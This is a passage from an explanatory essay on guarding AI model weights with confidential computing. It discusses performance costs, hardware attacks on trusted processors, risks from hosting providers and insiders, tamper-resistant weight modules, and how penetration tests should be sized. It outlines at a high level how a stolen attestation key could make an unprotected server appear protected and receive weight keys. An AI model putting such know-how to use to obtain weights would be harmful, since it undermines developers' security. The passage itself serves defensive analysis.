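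Protection also makes a cluster harder to run. NVIDIA disables detailed performance measurements on protected accelerators because precise timings can leak information about the data. Engineers investigating a failed training run would lose some of the tools they depend on most. Gekker and colleagues list this among the obstacles to wider use, along with the difficulty of responding to a break-in when nobody can inspect the protected memory.

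### Attacks on the hardware itself

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on protected processors from Intel and AMD, known as Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to the server, so none could be carried out over the internet. The equipment cost roughly $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM exposed data in protected memory. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secret keys that processors use to prove they are genuine. TEE.fail worked on the newer type of server that companies pair with NVIDIA's protected accelerators.

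None of the three attacks broke the accelerator, but they threatened both the secrecy of one machine's memory and the reliability of the processor's report that the machine is protected. A developer's key system relies partly on that report when it releases the key to the weights. Someone with a stolen processor key could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the system would send it the key to the weights.

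Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and Intel advised customers to keep their servers in secure buildings. That is a reasonable answer for a developer with its own data centre. RAND's rules for SL4 already require guards and digital systems to prevent any one or two people from reaching the protected machines without further approval, and ban phones, laptops and storage devices nearby. An attacker who reached the machines would still have to work on a running server unnoticed.

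But the researchers had university budgets, far smaller than those of the strongest attackers RAND considers. Gekker and colleagues write that today's protected areas were not built to withstand sustained attacks by such adversaries. Confidential computing is better understood as a way to keep out administrators, hypervisors and remote intruders, which make up much of the access footprint.

### Machines that somebody else owns

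Intel's advice does not help much where the host owns the building. The host's technicians open servers as part of their job, so they have the access that the published attacks needed. A developer can ask for a contract, background checks and cameras, but the developer still relies on the host to enforce these measures.

This affects more weights each year. Besides the big cloud platforms, developers use specialist hosts such as CoreWeave, whose customers include Anthropic, according to NVIDIA. Some now send models to customers' own premises. NVIDIA says Google is bringing its Gemini models to customers' data centres on Blackwell chips, using confidential computing to protect the model from the customer and the customer's data from Google. SpaceXAI and Dell have a similar arrangement. NVIDIA also offers AI labs "confidential bare-metal" machines, which a lab rents whole, runs and checks itself.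 NVIDIA says this keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. That is true of the provider's software, but its staff still have physical access to the machines.

A large American cloud company would ruin its business by stealing a customer's model, so the more realistic danger is a bribed or threatened employee, or a government that can give the host orders. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, raises this concern about US plans to put American chips in partner countries under American cloud companies. Local employees, data centre operators and foreign states would all be closer to the weights, and the whole network would be only as secure as its least secure chip and site.

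At SL3, RAND's standard for such sites forbids sharing the machines that hold weights with other organisations, though cloud machines are commonly shared. At SL4, the host must give the developer's hardware at least a room of its own. Attestation could add protection if the developer released keys only to machines it had registered at known sites. A thief would then need access to a registered machine, because he could not get the keys by using his own server to pose as a genuine one.

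Nuclear exporters have a comparable problem, because they have to send people to see whether a foreign vault is secure. A developer can check a server's software remotely in seconds, but it can't check the guards at the site that way.

### Secure weight modules compared

The published attacks are the main argument for building tamper-resistant secure weight modules. Gekker and colleagues want the module to detect intrusion and erase its secrets, so that a technician who opened it would destroy the copy of the weights rather than read it.

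Nobody has published a price for such a module. If it met the target of less than 10 per cent lost performance, the imaginary company would need up to 139 extra servers. That is more than the best results for confidential computing imply, but fewer than Wang and colleagues' results imply. The larger cost is probably the hardware. A company can use an ordinary accelerator for training one month and for customers the next, but it can't reassign a module that only answers questions. Confidential computing, by contrast, is mostly a setting on chips that companies already buy.

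A sealed module would also be hard to repair. If opening the case erases the contents, the company can't replace a faulty memory part and has to discard or return the whole module. If the company used 10,000 modules and 5 per cent failed each year, it would lose about ten a week, and each replacement would need the weights loaded again under supervision. Updating a module's internal software is also difficult, because an update changes the fingerprint that outsiders use to check that the module is genuine. With ordinary servers, a company can fix a flaw in the serving program the same day.

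Inference-only modules would be the most restrictive option for researchers, because they could not run training, fine-tuning or interpretability software, and a new kind of model might need a new chip. A protected virtual machine can run all of that software if the company has approved the code. Gekker and colleagues accept that a device for the most sensitive uses need not work with all existing software. A company could reasonably use modules for the finished models it places in other firms' buildings, and confidential computing at its own guarded sites for models it is still changing.

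### What would settle the matter

Speed tests can't show whether the protection holds. To find out, a developer would have to let independent testers attack a complete cluster and publish the results. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial testing firms can imitate criminals and some state groups, but none can fully imitate the strongest states. They suggest offsetting this by giving testers a head start, including insider logins, access to the building and full knowledge of the design. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart went further, asking for government support to have intelligence agencies do the testing.

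For weights in another company's data centre, the testers should begin with everything the host's own technicians have. The test should include the key system and the machines that train and convert the model, since an attacker would choose whichever was weakest. One failed attempt would not prove much. If testers try n times independently and fail each time, the highest success rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent standard, satisfies

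(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Ten failed attacks would be consistent with a success rate as high as about 26 per cent, and about 60 failures would bring that limit below 5 per cent. Few companies would pay for 60 full attacks by experts, so outsiders would learn more from how hard the testers tried and how far they got each time than from the number of attempts.

The other useful evidence would be a frontier developer's report that it runs its best model this way. Gekker and colleagues mention projects by Microsoft with OpenAI and by Amazon with Anthropic to bring confidential computing to commercial services, but give no figures for how much of those services the technology covers. If the imaginary company protected 99 per cent of its 1,250 servers, 12 or 13 would still hold complete copies in readable memory. The report should therefore give the share of all copies that run in protected mode, including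 those used for training, testing and conversion, and name the sites where the developer relies on someone else's guards. It should also state who can switch off the protection and how often anyone did so in the past year to fix a fault.
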